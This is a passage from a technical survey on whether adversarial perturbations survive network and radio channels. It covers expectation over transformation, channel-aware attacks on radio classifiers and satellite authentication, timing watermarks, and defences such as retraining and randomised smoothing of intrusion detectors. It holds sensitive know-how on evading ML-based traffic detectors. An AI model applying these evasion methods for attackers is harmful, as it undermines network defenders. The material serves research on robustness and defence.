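Several of the effects predicted earlier therefore lack direct evidence on packet networks. Nobody has measured how often a perturbation of timing alone survives tens of milliseconds of jitter, or how much evasion falls when the network drops a dummy packet or shifts a padded packet to another position. Nobody has tested a classifier on altered data after live TCP software has merged and resent it, either.

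A suitable experiment would classify altered and unaltered flows, each with and without the channel. Suppose altered flows receive the target label 80 per cent of the time without the channel and 60 per cent with it, and unaltered flows receive it 3 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. The channel lowers the evasion rate by 20 percentage points, but it lowers the net evasion rate, which subtracts the rate for unaltered flows, by 27 points, from 77 to 50. An experimenter who omitted the unaltered flows would underestimate the channel's effect.

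Running Wu and colleagues' classifiers on the flows that came through the overloaded link in their load test would give a first estimate of the evasion rate under packet loss. This estimate would be rough, because three runs of 20 flows at each load leave a margin of error of about 10 points.

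## Can a perturbation be designed to survive the channel?

Researchers designed most of the attacks in the previous section as if the classifier would receive exactly what the sender transmitted. If such a perturbation fails on a real path, the reason may be that it wasn't designed for one. A channel-aware attack includes a model of the channel in the search for a perturbation. Researchers have built such attacks for photographed objects and radio signals, where they often survive disturbances that defeat ordinary perturbations. The closest precedent for packet flows is the flow watermark, a timing pattern designed to withstand jitter and loss.

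### Averaging over many simulated channels

The general method came out of a dispute over printed images, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues describe in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). One group had printed adversarial images and photographed them roughly head-on with a phone, and the photographs still fooled a classifier. Other groups found that the effect often vanished when the viewpoint or lighting changed, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk. The claim that jitter and loss will erase adversarial traffic follows the same reasoning.

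Athalye and colleagues responded with expectation over transformation (EOT). It scores a perturbation on many randomly transformed copies of the input and searches for the one with the best average score. In the notation used earlier for network channels, the search chooses x′ to maximise

E[log p(t | Y′)] − λ E[d(Y′, Y)].

Here p(t | Y′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label t when it receives Y′. Y is what the same channel, with the same random draws, would deliver from the unperturbed flow. The function d measures how far Y′ is from Y, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The averages are over the network conditions θ and the random draws ω.

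The search draws a few random channels, computes which small change to x′ would raise the average score, makes that change and draws again. Suppose perturbation A succeeds 95 per cent of the time on an undisturbed path and 40 per cent on a jittery one, while perturbation B succeeds 85 and 70 per cent of the time respectively. A search that ignores the channel selects A, whereas one that averages over the jittery path usually selects B, but not always, because the logarithm gives extra weight to channels on which the target label is very improbable. An evaluator should therefore report the evasion rate separately from the score.

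Athalye and colleagues chose the target labels at random and counted how often the classifier gave them.

| Test | Views per object | Share labelled as the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated distortions | 1,000 | 96.4% |
| 200 textured 3D objects, simulated views | 100 | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% |

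In the simulations, unperturbed images and objects received the target label about 0.01 per cent of the time, so almost all of the effect came from the perturbation. The printed objects are more instructive because the search used only a rough model of lighting, camera noise and printing errors, yet the perturbations still worked in real photographs. A channel model evidently doesn't have to be exact, although Athalye and colleagues stress that EOT guarantees nothing outside the distribution it averages over.

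*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library with a wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations, so evaluators do not have to write this averaging themselves.

The score a perturbation reaches during the search can badly overstate how well it survives the channel, so only a test on fresh noise draws shows its survival. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, measured this on a simulated radio system in which a neural network decodes each message. When the search used one noise draw per message, the winning perturbation appeared to cause errors in 68 per cent of messages, but on fresh noise it caused them in 24 per cent. With ten draws per message, the figures were 39 and 25 per cent, and the search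 took six times as long. The extra draws made the score more accurate but did not clearly make the perturbation stronger.

EOT cannot exceed the limit derived earlier for timing perturbations, because that limit applies to every perturbation of a given size. Together, a channel-aware search and the limit bound the highest rate an adversary could achieve under the assumed jitter, the search from below and the limit from above.

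### Radio links

Radio researchers have studied the question most directly. A transmitter encodes bits by varying a wave's strength, phase or frequency, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from samples of the received signal, which can help a spectrum monitor or an eavesdropper. Noise adds random values to those samples. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the signal with that of the noise, in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the same power, and at −10 dB a tenth. Fading changes the signal's strength and phase, mainly because reflected copies of the wave reinforce or cancel one another.

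Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated an adversary who transmits a perturbation δ from a separate antenna while a legitimate transmitter sends a signal x. The receiver gets

r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n,

where Hₜ and Hₐ describe the fading on the two paths and n is noise. The classifier had to distinguish eleven modulations from 128 samples at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. In this model, distance alone cuts the perturbation's amplitude to about a five-hundredth, and fading then changes the strength and phase of each sample at random.

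At low power, a perturbation designed without Hₐ barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Perturbations designed for the known Hₐ reduced it much further at the same power, but how the adversary used that knowledge also mattered. One design did poorly. It cancelled the fading in advance so that the perturbation arrived in its intended shape. If one sample arrives at full strength and another at a tenth of it, this design spends 99 per cent of its power on the weaker one. The best design concentrated its power on the samples that the path carried well.

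Kim and colleagues then tested an adversary that knew the exact signal but only the distribution of the fading. It simulated many channels, computed a perturbation for each and extracted the direction they had most in common. The result did worse than a general-purpose perturbation designed for the exact channel without knowledge of the exact signal, so in this setting knowing the channel helped the adversary more than knowing the signal.

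A perturbation designed for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with different fading, unless the adversary designed it for both. Other conditions in the simulation favoured the adversary, who always transmitted in perfect synchrony with the signal and, in most tests, knew the classifier's internal parameters.

Added noise erased the universal perturbations that Sandler and colleagues tested, but perturbations computed for each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation (a perturbation-to-noise ratio of 0 dB). In one of their transmissions, the perturbation was 14 dB weaker than the signal. Noise as strong as that perturbation would leave a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB, and their classifier averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy at signal-to-noise ratios above 10 dB. Noise can therefore swamp a perturbation while doing little harm to the classification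 of clean signals.

They also sent signals between two radios 4 to 16 feet apart. Accuracy at 4 feet was 5.4 per cent lower than in simulation for clean signals and 3.7 per cent lower for perturbed ones. From 4 to 16 feet, the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent for both clean and perturbed signals. Random noise of the same strength as the perturbation did little damage, so the perturbation's pattern caused the errors.

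The perturbations survived this link, but the link was easy. The signals started more than 25 dB above the noise, and a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks. Sandler and colleagues also found it crucial to apply random phase shifts while designing the universal perturbations. This is a simple case of averaging over channels.

### Harder radio tests since 2025

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, put a filter between the perturbed signal and a classifier of 26 modulations. The filter removes all frequencies except those the signal occupies. Each perturbation had a hundredth of the signal's power. Four standard methods fooled the classifier on 92 to 98 per cent of signals without the filter and 41 to 45 per cent with it. A fifth method confined the perturbation to the frequencies that the filter keeps, and its success rate fell only from 93 to 90 per cent. That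 rate stayed near 88 per cent or above with other filter types and widths.

The filter removes the same frequencies every time, so this test provides little evidence about random noise or fading. Wen and colleagues also give no error rate for clean signals after filtering, so some of the remaining 41 to 45 per cent may be caused by the filter itself. Still, a defender who saw only the first four methods would have concluded that filtering halves the threat.

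In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) targeted a system that authenticates Iridium satellites by the tiny irregularities each transmitter leaves in its signal. In a spoofing attack, the adversary replays a genuine message and tries to remove the traces of their own transmitter. A neural network was trained to do this. At every training step, its output passed through real radios and a device that emulates fading.

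The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject messages equally often. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the system was guessing.

| Channel | Simple replay | Replay trained with the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense urban, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

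Training with the channel recovered most of what the adversary had lost in the rural channel, but barely helped in the dense urban one. Smailes and colleagues attribute the urban failure to fading that the network could not consistently undo.

The same urban channel offered little protection against jamming, in which the adversary only wants the system to reject genuine messages. An optimised jamming signal with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the genuine signal's power produced a 50 per cent error rate, and the choice of channel made little difference. Jamming can use any sufficiently large change to the fingerprint, whereas spoofing must reproduce a particular fingerprint, so a channel that prevents a specific false label may do nothing to prevent errors in general.

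An adversary who can measure the channel while transmitting has less need to average over possible channel conditions. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAW, a system for routers that defends against software that can recognise people's movements from the way their bodies alter Wi-Fi signals. GRAW perturbs the known signal at the start of each packet, which the receiving device uses to estimate the channel. It bases each perturbation on the router's most recent channel measurements and updates it about every 20 ms.

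In a live radio test, GRAW made the recognition software misclassify more than half of the activities when the perturbation had about 40 per cent of the known signal's power. The Wi-Fi link still delivered 99.7 per cent of packets. On recorded data, the designers also trained attacks in rooms with a clear line of sight and tested them without one. Two methods that reused precomputed perturbations needed more than three times the known signal's power to reduce the software to guessing, while GRAW needed much less.

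Ho and colleagues tested a perturbation with a quarter of the signal's power under simulated fading and other impairments. They subtracted the errors each channel caused by itself, as in the net evasion rate. The perturbation still increased errors under several kinds of fading and under timing and frequency offsets, but the increase shrank when distance severely weakened the signal. Their perturbation was universal, so the fragility Sandler and colleagues found does not apply to every universal perturbation.

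Other recent radio work leaves out the channel. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, report a success rate of 81.7 per cent for an adversary with almost no knowledge of the target, but they added the perturbation to the classifier's input after the receiver had processed the signal. The result shows that a perturbation can transfer between models, but the experiment did not test whether it can survive transmission.

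### Timing marks that survive jitter

Flow watermarks are usually used to show that two flows at different places belong to the same connection. *RAINBOW* (Houmansadr, Kiyavash and Borisov, 2009) introduced a watermark that changes the gaps between packets by very small amounts. This watermark is the first version of the scheme whose jitter model an earlier section described.

The first device stores the original gaps between the flow's packets, then changes them according to a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The detector subtracts the stored gaps from the ones it observes, leaving the mark plus the jitter. It then adds the remainders where the pattern has a plus and subtracts them where it has a minus. The mark shifts the total in the same direction at every gap, while the jitter partly cancels out.

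The limit derived earlier gives the benefit of this repetition. Suppose the first device delays half of the packets by 4 ms and the rest not at all, and the path adds independent Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of s = 10 ms. Each packet deviates from the mean delay by 2 ms, so the mark's total length over n packets is d = 2√n ms. An ideal detector that errs equally often in both directions has an error rate of Φ(−d/2s).

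| Packets observed | Error rate of an ideal detector |
|---|---|
| 30 | 29% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 300 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

A mark much smaller than the jitter is therefore almost useless over 30 packets but very reliable over 1,000. *RAINBOW* used a few hundred packets in tests on the PlanetLab research network.

The mark can be so small because the detector has a stored copy of the original gaps. Houmansadr and colleagues report delays hundreds of times smaller than those of earlier watermarks, whose detectors had no copy of the original flow. Without that copy, the natural variation in the gaps acts as additional noise. If this raised the total noise from 10 to 100 ms, the detector would need a hundred times as many packets for the same error rate.

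*TagIt* (2017), which presents a scheme that works without a stored copy, points out that using one requires the marking device and the detector to communicate continuously about the flows they see. The amount of communication grows with the number of flows.

Packet loss is harder to handle than jitter because it shifts the position of every later gap. A detector that doesn't account for this will compare the rest of the flow with the wrong part of the pattern, so a loss halfway through destroys about half of the evidence.

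Watermark designers have two main remedies. One is to apply the mark to time intervals that contain many packets, so that losing one packet changes little. But such marks usually need longer delays, and an observer may detect them by comparing several marked flows, as *Multi-Flow Attacks Against Network Flow Watermarks* describes. The other remedy, used in *Invisible Flow Watermarks for Channels with Dependent Substitution, Deletion, and Bursty Insertion*, is to keep the mark in the individual gaps between packets, where it is harder to see, and add an error-correcting code.

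The simplest such code repeats each bit of the mark and takes a majority vote. If the channel independently flips 20 per cent of bits, five copies reduce the error rate to about 6 per cent, but the mark then needs five times as many packets. A code for packet loss must also locate the missing packets. *RAINBOW* has an extension for dropped and merged packets, which its designers say requires somewhat longer observation.

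Unlike a cooperating receiver, a traffic classifier has no secret pattern, no copy of the original flow and no procedure for realigning a record after a loss. Redundancy helps an adversary only if the classifier already combines evidence from many packets, and only within the part of the flow that it reads.

### What survival costs

A perturbation that must withstand noise usually has to be larger. Suppose a clean flow lies 10 ms from a flat decision boundary. Without jitter, a perturbation slightly longer than 10 ms is enough to cross it. To stay across it in 90 per cent of runs with jitter, the perturbed flow must lie beyond the boundary by 1.28 times the jitter's standard deviation.

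| Jitter | Perturbation needed for 90% success | Clean flows that cross anyway |
|---|---|---|
| none | just over 10 ms | 0% |
| 2 ms | 12.6 ms | about 0% |
| 5 ms | 16.4 ms | 2% |
| 20 ms | 35.6 ms | 31% |

With 20 ms of jitter, the adversary needs a perturbation more than three times as large, and the net evasion rate is still only 59 percentage points because jitter alone pushes many clean flows across the decision boundary. Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency in images, where a perturbation can be smaller if it has to withstand only rotation rather than rotation, shifting and rescaling together. On their scale of colour difference, the 3D objects needed changes about a hundred times larger than the flat images.

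The adversary must also choose what range of channels to prepare for. A perturbation designed for a narrow range may fail on any path outside it, but widening the range may leave no single perturbation that works throughout. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of two ways that EOT can fail, the other being a size limit too tight for any perturbation to succeed. *Amoeba*'s training on lossy recordings suggests that preparing for some variety weakens the attack only slightly, although in that experiment the loss came before the perturbation.

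When a classifier decides early, the adversary has fewer packets over which to repeat a perturbation, so the delays must be larger to be as reliable. In the watermark example, delays of 4 ms over 300 packets gave an error rate of 4 per cent. To achieve the same rate with 30 packets, the delays would have to be about 12.6 ms. The adversary therefore loses most of the benefit of a long flow if the classifier reads only the first 30 packets.

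A perturbation that survives the channel can still be detected, and larger changes are easier to notice. Smailes and colleagues trained a second network to tell genuine messages from false ones as part of training their spoofing network. Even over the dense urban channel, this second network separated genuine messages from replayed ones with an equal error rate of 0.4 per cent, and the result held when they swapped the adversary's radios. The original authentication system had an error rate of about 26 per cent on the same channel. *RAINBOW* passed its designers' statistical tests, but later detectors found its marks.

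### From radio signals to packets

Jitter adds to a packet's arrival time much as noise adds to a radio sample, so the radio findings about noise should partly carry over to timing perturbations. The match is imperfect because queues produce correlated delays and never reverse the order of packets. In the radio work, noise erased universal perturbations more easily than perturbations computed for each signal. A live sender doesn't know the whole flow in advance, which makes perturbations computed for each flow harder to use. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues therefore both used perturbations that do not depend on the particular flow. No one has tested whether perturbations computed for each flow would survive jitter better.

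Packet networks have no close counterpart to fading. A link doesn't shrink 100 bytes of padding to 10 or reverse the sign of an added delay. The channel-unaware perturbations that Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues tested failed mainly because fading changed their strength and phase, so their failure should not be taken as evidence that packet perturbations will fail too. Padding that fools one sensor should not be expected to fail at the next if no device between them merges or splits packets, though timing perturbations may affect the two sensors differently.

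The filter in Wen and colleagues' experiment resembles some of the processing that packets undergo. A sensor that rounds times to the nearest millisecond or reassembles a TCP stream always removes certain changes. An adversary who knows this can avoid relying on those changes. Predictable processing is therefore a weaker safeguard than its effect on channel-unaware attacks suggests.

Measuring the channel during transmission is also less useful for packets. GRAW can reuse a recent measurement because a Wi-Fi channel changes little within 20 ms. A TCP sender measures delay and loss from acknowledgements, roughly one round trip late. These measurements can show that a path is congested, but not which of the next packets a router will drop. A classifier that decides after 30 packets may finish before the sender has measured much.

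Packet loss differs most from radio noise because it removes a packet and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a classifier uses only the size of the largest packet, and the sender has padded one packet to raise it. If the network drops 2 per cent of packets and nothing resends them, the padded packet arrives 98 per cent of the time. With two padded packets, at least one arrives 99.96 per cent of the time, so a little redundancy nearly eliminates the protection that packet loss gives the classifier. If the classifier reads packets by position, the second padded packet helps much less, because losing one packet near the start of the flow shifts both out of position.

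Averaging over simulated losses could favour perturbations that work in several positions, but nobody has measured how much larger they would have to be. The search is also harder than it is for images. One extra byte can determine whether a packet fits into a full buffer or whether TCP merges two pieces of data, so a small change may leave the score unchanged or shift it abruptly. Ho and colleagues' evolutionary search avoids this problem in principle because it can rank candidates by their scores alone.

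An evaluator could run such a search with an emulator in the loop, as Smailes and colleagues did with radio hardware, but it would be slow. A flow of 30 packets sent 20 ms apart lasts about 0.6 seconds, so testing one candidate 400 times in sequence takes about four minutes. Adding noise to recorded flows is fast enough for the search, and the emulator can then test the few remaining candidates.

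## Does channel noise also disturb the classifier, and can it serve as a defence?

Jitter and loss alter clean traffic too, so a classifier can still mislabel traffic after the channel has erased an adversarial perturbation. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of video calls on a stable path and 70 per cent on a jittery one. Even if the jittery path erases a perturbation completely, the classifier will recognise only 70 per cent of the perturbed calls.

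Before counting noise as protection, a defender therefore needs to know how often it changes labels by itself and in which direction.

### Evasion without an adversarial search

In 2018, Homoliak and colleagues showed that untargeted disturbance can hide attacks. In a virtual network, they attacked six vulnerable services, including the Apache Tomcat web server and the Samba file server, first normally and then under 17 kinds of disturbance, most of which they produced with NetEm. Besides the heavy loss and long random delays described earlier, the settings included constant delays of 1 and 8 seconds, 5 per cent duplication and reordering of up to half the packets. Other settings corrupted packets, lowered the maximum packet size or combined several effects. The researchers chose the settings for variety and kept those under which the attacks still worked, without searching for changes that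 would fool a particular classifier.

The data contained 10,805 legitimate TCP connections, mostly from a campus network, along with 162 undisturbed and 478 disturbed attacks. Five standard classifiers used features of each connection, mainly packet sizes and counts. The table shows their results before and after training on disturbed traffic.

| Classifier | Undisturbed attacks detected | Disturbed attacks detected | All attacks detected after retraining | False positives before | False positives after |
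|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes with kernels | 98.2% | 52.3% | 98.8% | 0.02% | 0.99% |
| Decision tree | 95.7% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| Support vector machine | 82.7% | 15.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Logistic regression | 71.0% | 63.2% | 97.5% | 0.20% | 1.68% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 97.5% | 81.8% | 98.6% | 8.14% | 3.75% |

The disturbances lowered detection by between 7.8 percentage points (logistic regression) and 66.8 points (the support vector machine). The three most flexible models, at the top of the table, lost the most. Homoliak and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because those models had matched the training attacks too closely.

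On average across the classifiers, 60 per cent of disturbed attacks on Tomcat escaped detection, compared with 30 per cent of those on a Windows file-sharing service. Undisturbed attacks on Tomcat had almost constant packet sizes, and disturbance made them vary, as they do in legitimate traffic. Attacks on the Windows service already varied, so further variation made less difference.

Random noise can thus move malicious traffic towards the harmless class. Ordinary jitter and loss are much weaker and should have a smaller effect.

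### Training on disturbed traffic

Homoliak and colleagues then trained and tested the classifiers on all the data, including disturbed attacks, using five-fold cross-validation. They also selected new features. Every classifier now detected at least 97.5 per cent of attacks, but four of the five raised more false alarms.

Even a small rise in the false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. If a million connections included 100 attacks, with the same mix of disturbed and undisturbed attacks as in the experiment, the support vector machine would detect about 26 of them and raise 100 false alarms before retraining. After retraining, it would detect nearly all 100 but raise 1,300 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real would fall from about one in five to one in fourteen. The false-positive rate before retraining is a rough estimate, because 0.01 per cent of 10,805 connections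 is a single false alarm.

The benefit extended to most disturbances that were absent from training. When the researchers left one kind of disturbance out of training and then tested on it, the classifiers detected on average 98 to 100 per cent of attacks altered by delay, loss, duplication, reordering or damage. For fragmentation, average detection fell to 81 per cent, and the support vector machine detected only 61 per cent, probably because most of the features depended on packet length.

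The data on legitimate traffic was weaker. Only 109 disturbed connections came from simulated normal use. Another 2,252 came from password-guessing attacks, whose individual login attempts the researchers labelled as legitimate. The classifiers might therefore have partly learned to treat heavy disturbance as a sign of an attack. If so, a customer on a poor mobile link could trigger alarms. Homoliak and colleagues give no separate false-positive rate for disturbed legitimate connections. A defender who retrains a classifier should measure that rate and disturb attack and legitimate traffic equally.

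More recent work also treats natural and adversarial changes together. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* requires a model to withstand both and uses formal verification tools to work towards this. Huang (2025), in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, uses adversarial and naturally corrupted versions of traffic records to transfer robustness from one detector to another.

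### How much timing noise a recent detector tolerates

In *AEGIS*, Ferrel (2026) tested a neural network that detects botnets and disguised tunnels from 1,000 consecutive packets. The model uses each packet's size, direction, share of payload, two TCP fields and the time since the previous packet. Ferrel added Gaussian noise to test how well the model tolerates timing changes. The F1 score combines the share of malicious sequences the model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score.

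| Noise | F1 score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.9952 |
| 5% | 0.9913 |
| 10% | 0.9753 |
| 15% | 0.5939 |

Ferrel does not state what the percentages are relative to, so a defender cannot compare the 15 per cent threshold with jitter measured on a real path. If they are percentages of each gap, 15 per cent of a 20 ms gap is 3 ms, which is less than the jitter on many wireless paths. If they are percentages of the scaled values that enter the network, the noise in milliseconds would depend on the length of the gap.

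The F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error increased. With the mix of malicious and harmless sequences in Ferrel's test set, a score of 0.5939 could mean that the model missed 58 per cent of malicious sequences and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every malicious sequence and flagged 64 per cent of harmless ones. Missed malicious sequences would help an adversary, while that many false alarms would make the detector unusable on a noisy network.

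Ferrel argues that no adversary could sustain 15 per cent noise without damaging their own control channel, but does not test this. The claim seems unlikely to hold for most TCP connections, since TCP delivers the same data whether packets arrive 17 or 23 ms apart. Some of the attacks that Homoliak and colleagues ran succeeded with every outgoing packet delayed by 8 seconds.

One threshold in *AEGIS* must balance tolerating natural jitter against catching disguised traffic. Part of the detector raises an alarm when a measure of randomness falls too far below its average for harmless traffic. Normal jitter caused false alarms when Ferrel set the permitted fall below 0.05, and some disguised traffic escaped detection when it was above 0.20, so Ferrel settled on 0.12. The model and its code are private, so outsiders cannot easily check how this setting would work on their own networks.

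### Voting over noisy copies

A defender can also deliberately add noise to copies of the recorded flow, rather than to the packets themselves. In this method, called randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of a record, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proved the method's guarantees.

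Let p be the probability that the underlying classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to the record with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winning label. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ used earlier, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof uses the worst possible classifier with the same p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a change of length r lowers the original label's probability most when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change. Even then, that probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which exceeds one half if r is less than R.

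The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of votes, so the calculation uses a cautious lower bound. The table assumes 200 votes, 99.9 per cent confidence and noise of 20 ms on each packet's arrival time.

| Votes for the winning label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 110 of 200 | 44% | none, so the defender abstains |
| 180 of 200 | 82% | 18 ms |
| 200 of 200 | 97% | 37 ms |

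For a classifier that uses the gaps between packets, the earlier perturbation, which delayed every second packet in a 30-packet flow by 10 ms, has a length of 27.4 ms. A unanimous vote is enough to show that this perturbation cannot have changed the label, but a vote of 180 to 20 is not.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) tested the method on two language models with 8 billion parameters, which classify flows from text descriptions of their features. Li added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as ports, flags and the sizes of the attacker's own packets. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 in scaled units. Certified accuracy was the share of flows that received the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.05.

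On two data sets, models trained only on clean records reached a certified accuracy of 14 to 57 per cent. Training with two noisy copies of each record raised it to between 68 and 100 per cent. On a third data set, two copies gave the two models only 4 and 10 per cent, while four copies gave 76 and 69 per cent. On the first data set, though, using four copies instead of two lowered one model's certified accuracy from 76 to 61 per cent.

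The choice of which features received noise also mattered. When Li added noise to every feature at test time, one model abstained on 68 per cent of flows, compared with 8 per cent when only the attacker's features were noisy. Much of that difference arose because the model had never trained with noise on the other features. On the same data set, Li's method had a certified accuracy between 4 and 19 points higher than that of a model trained with noise on every feature.

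Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On that data set, a model trained on clean records was about 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 to 82 per cent for the smoothed models, depending on the noise. Stronger noise widened one model's median radius from 0.46 to 0.96 but lowered its accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent.

The computing burden is even greater. Li's running times imply that each flow takes roughly 7 to 20 seconds on one large graphics processor, and Li rules out real-time use. Smaller classifiers would be much faster. Two tree-based models reached a certified accuracy of 37 to 80 per cent without training on noise.

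In *MARS*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) adapt the noise to each feature and use the slope of the smoothed classifier to enlarge the certified region. They tested two neural-network detectors on data from CIC-IDS-2018, a public set of normal and malicious traffic. One detector kept 100 per cent certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.4, while earlier methods began to fail just above 0.15. On adversarial botnet records, *MARS* improved the other detector's accuracy by 10 to 34 per cent over no defence, depending on the attack.

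Huang and colleagues also report results under "latency" and "packet loss", which they simulated by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to clean records at three strengths, not by sending traffic over a slow or lossy network. *MARS* was more accurate than BARS, the previous best method, by 8.53 per cent on corrupted harmless records and 7.5 per cent on corrupted botnet records.

Gaussian noise is a poor model of packet loss. It raises a packet count as often as it lowers it, whereas unrepaired loss before the sensor can only lower it. It also doesn't move later packets into earlier positions, as loss does. The test favours these defences because they normally vote over inputs with Gaussian noise added. The gains show better tolerance of noisy features, but gains on a real lossy link might be quite different.

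The most sensitive features in *MARS* were based on gaps between packets, and the most robust were based on the lengths of packets sent forward. A defender expecting jitter could therefore start by making the classifier rely less on gaps.

### Why natural jitter gives no certificate

Jitter also adds random noise to arrival times, but it protects the classifier less than randomised smoothing does, because smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a flow and the network delivers only one. Suppose a flow receives the correct one of two labels with probability 90 per cent under noise of 20 ms. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 20 ms lowers this to 61 per cent. A majority vote over 200 noisy copies would still be correct about 99.9 per cent of the time, but a classifier that sees only one copy would be wrong 39 per cent of the time.

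The defender also cannot estimate p from a single delivery. Resending the flow would not solve this, because it would require the sender's cooperation and the network might have changed by then.

The distribution of the noise is also unknown. If it is heavy-tailed, a radius calculated from the overall standard deviation would overstate the protection most packets receive. The adversary may also be able to wait for a period of low noise, which would not help against a defender who adds noise to recorded copies of the traffic after the adversary's last chance to act.

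If the distribution of jitter is known, the total-variation bound limits how much a perturbation can change the average error rate, but it cannot certify the label of an individual flow.

Even deliberate smoothing does not undo the channel's effect on clean traffic. Its certificate compares the perturbed record with the record that the same jitter would have produced without the perturbation. If jitter has already made a video call resemble a download, the vote may certify the wrong label, "download", with a large radius, because the certificate guarantees only that small further changes will not alter the label.

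### From features to packets

Most certificates for traffic classifiers apply to a vector of features, but an adversary changes packets. One small change to a packet can alter several features, as padding packet 8 did in the example flow. After scaling, the combined change could easily exceed the certified radius.

A radius in scaled units is also hard to interpret. If every feature is scaled to a range of 1, a radius of 0.05 allows a change of 75 bytes in a packet length that ranges up to 1,500 bytes, but 6 seconds in a duration that ranges up to two minutes. Reversing a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a TCP flag appeared, is a change of 1, which is more than twice the largest radius that 200 votes can certify at Li's main noise setting. Yet a sender may need only one packet to make that change.

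Li's certificate also assumes that the features without noise stay unchanged. On CIC-IDS-2018, these include the average gap between packets across both directions, which Li excludes because the attacker cannot set it precisely. But an attacker who delays packets still changes that average, which puts the record outside the certificate, however small the delay. Jitter also changes these features.

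However, Li points out that the certified region includes combinations of features that no real flow could have. Because the certificate also has to cover this impossible traffic, the classifier may be more resistant to feasible changes than the radius indicates.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CertTA* that earlier certificates do not adequately cover attacks that combine padding and delay with dummy packets. Their smoothing method handles these changes together, and it gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods in tests on six traffic models and two data sets.

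Against inserted packets, a defender can replace Gaussian noise with random deletion, as in *RS-Del* (2023). Its certificates use edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Random deletion is a deliberate counterpart to packet loss, but natural loss is too weak to replace it, as a simple case shows.

Suppose the defender deletes each recorded packet with probability q before classifying a copy, and the adversary has inserted one dummy packet without changing anything else. The dummy is deleted from a share q of the copies, which then have the same distribution as copies of the clean flow. If the classifier labels clean copies correctly with probability p, it labels copies of the altered flow correctly with probability at least qp. With k dummies, the lower bound is qᵏp.

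With q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the correct label keeps a narrow majority even after six insertions, because 0.9⁶ × 0.95 is about 0.505. If the defender relied on a natural loss rate of 2 per cent instead, the guaranteed minimum probability of the correct label after one insertion would be only 1.9 per cent. However, heavy deletion makes classification harder, because at q = 0.9 the classifier has to recognise a 30-packet flow from an average of three packets. The certificate also does not cover padding or added delay.

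### Normalisers and added delay

A traffic normaliser rewrites packets into a standard form before they reach the detector. For example, it can resolve ambiguities in a TCP stream that an attacker could otherwise exploit. Homoliak and colleagues note that normalisers reduce throughput and that attackers can overload them, because the device must store the state of many connections. They suggest training the detector on disturbed traffic instead. Their weak results on unseen fragmentation show that the training data must then include the disturbances that a normaliser would have removed.

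Normalising the timing is harder. If a gateway releases packets only every 20 ms, each packet waits about 10 ms on average. If an adversary delays packets by 10 ms, about half of them will miss their release time and leave 20 ms later, twice the delay the adversary added. The rest will leave when they would have anyway, which hides the delay.

A gateway could instead add random delay to live packets. According to the earlier calculation, independent Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of 50 ms would limit the net evasion rate of the alternating 10 ms perturbation to 22 percentage points. But a gateway cannot send a packet before it arrives, so to approximate this distribution it would have to hold packets for about 150 ms on average, roughly ten times the median delay on the 5G links measured around Copenhagen.

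That much independent jitter would also reverse the order of two packets sent 20 ms apart about 39 per cent of the time. Keeping the packets in order would make their delays correlated, and correlated jitter is much worse at hiding an alternating pattern. The classifier would also become less accurate, because a clean flow 10 ms from a flat decision boundary would cross it 42 per cent of the time.

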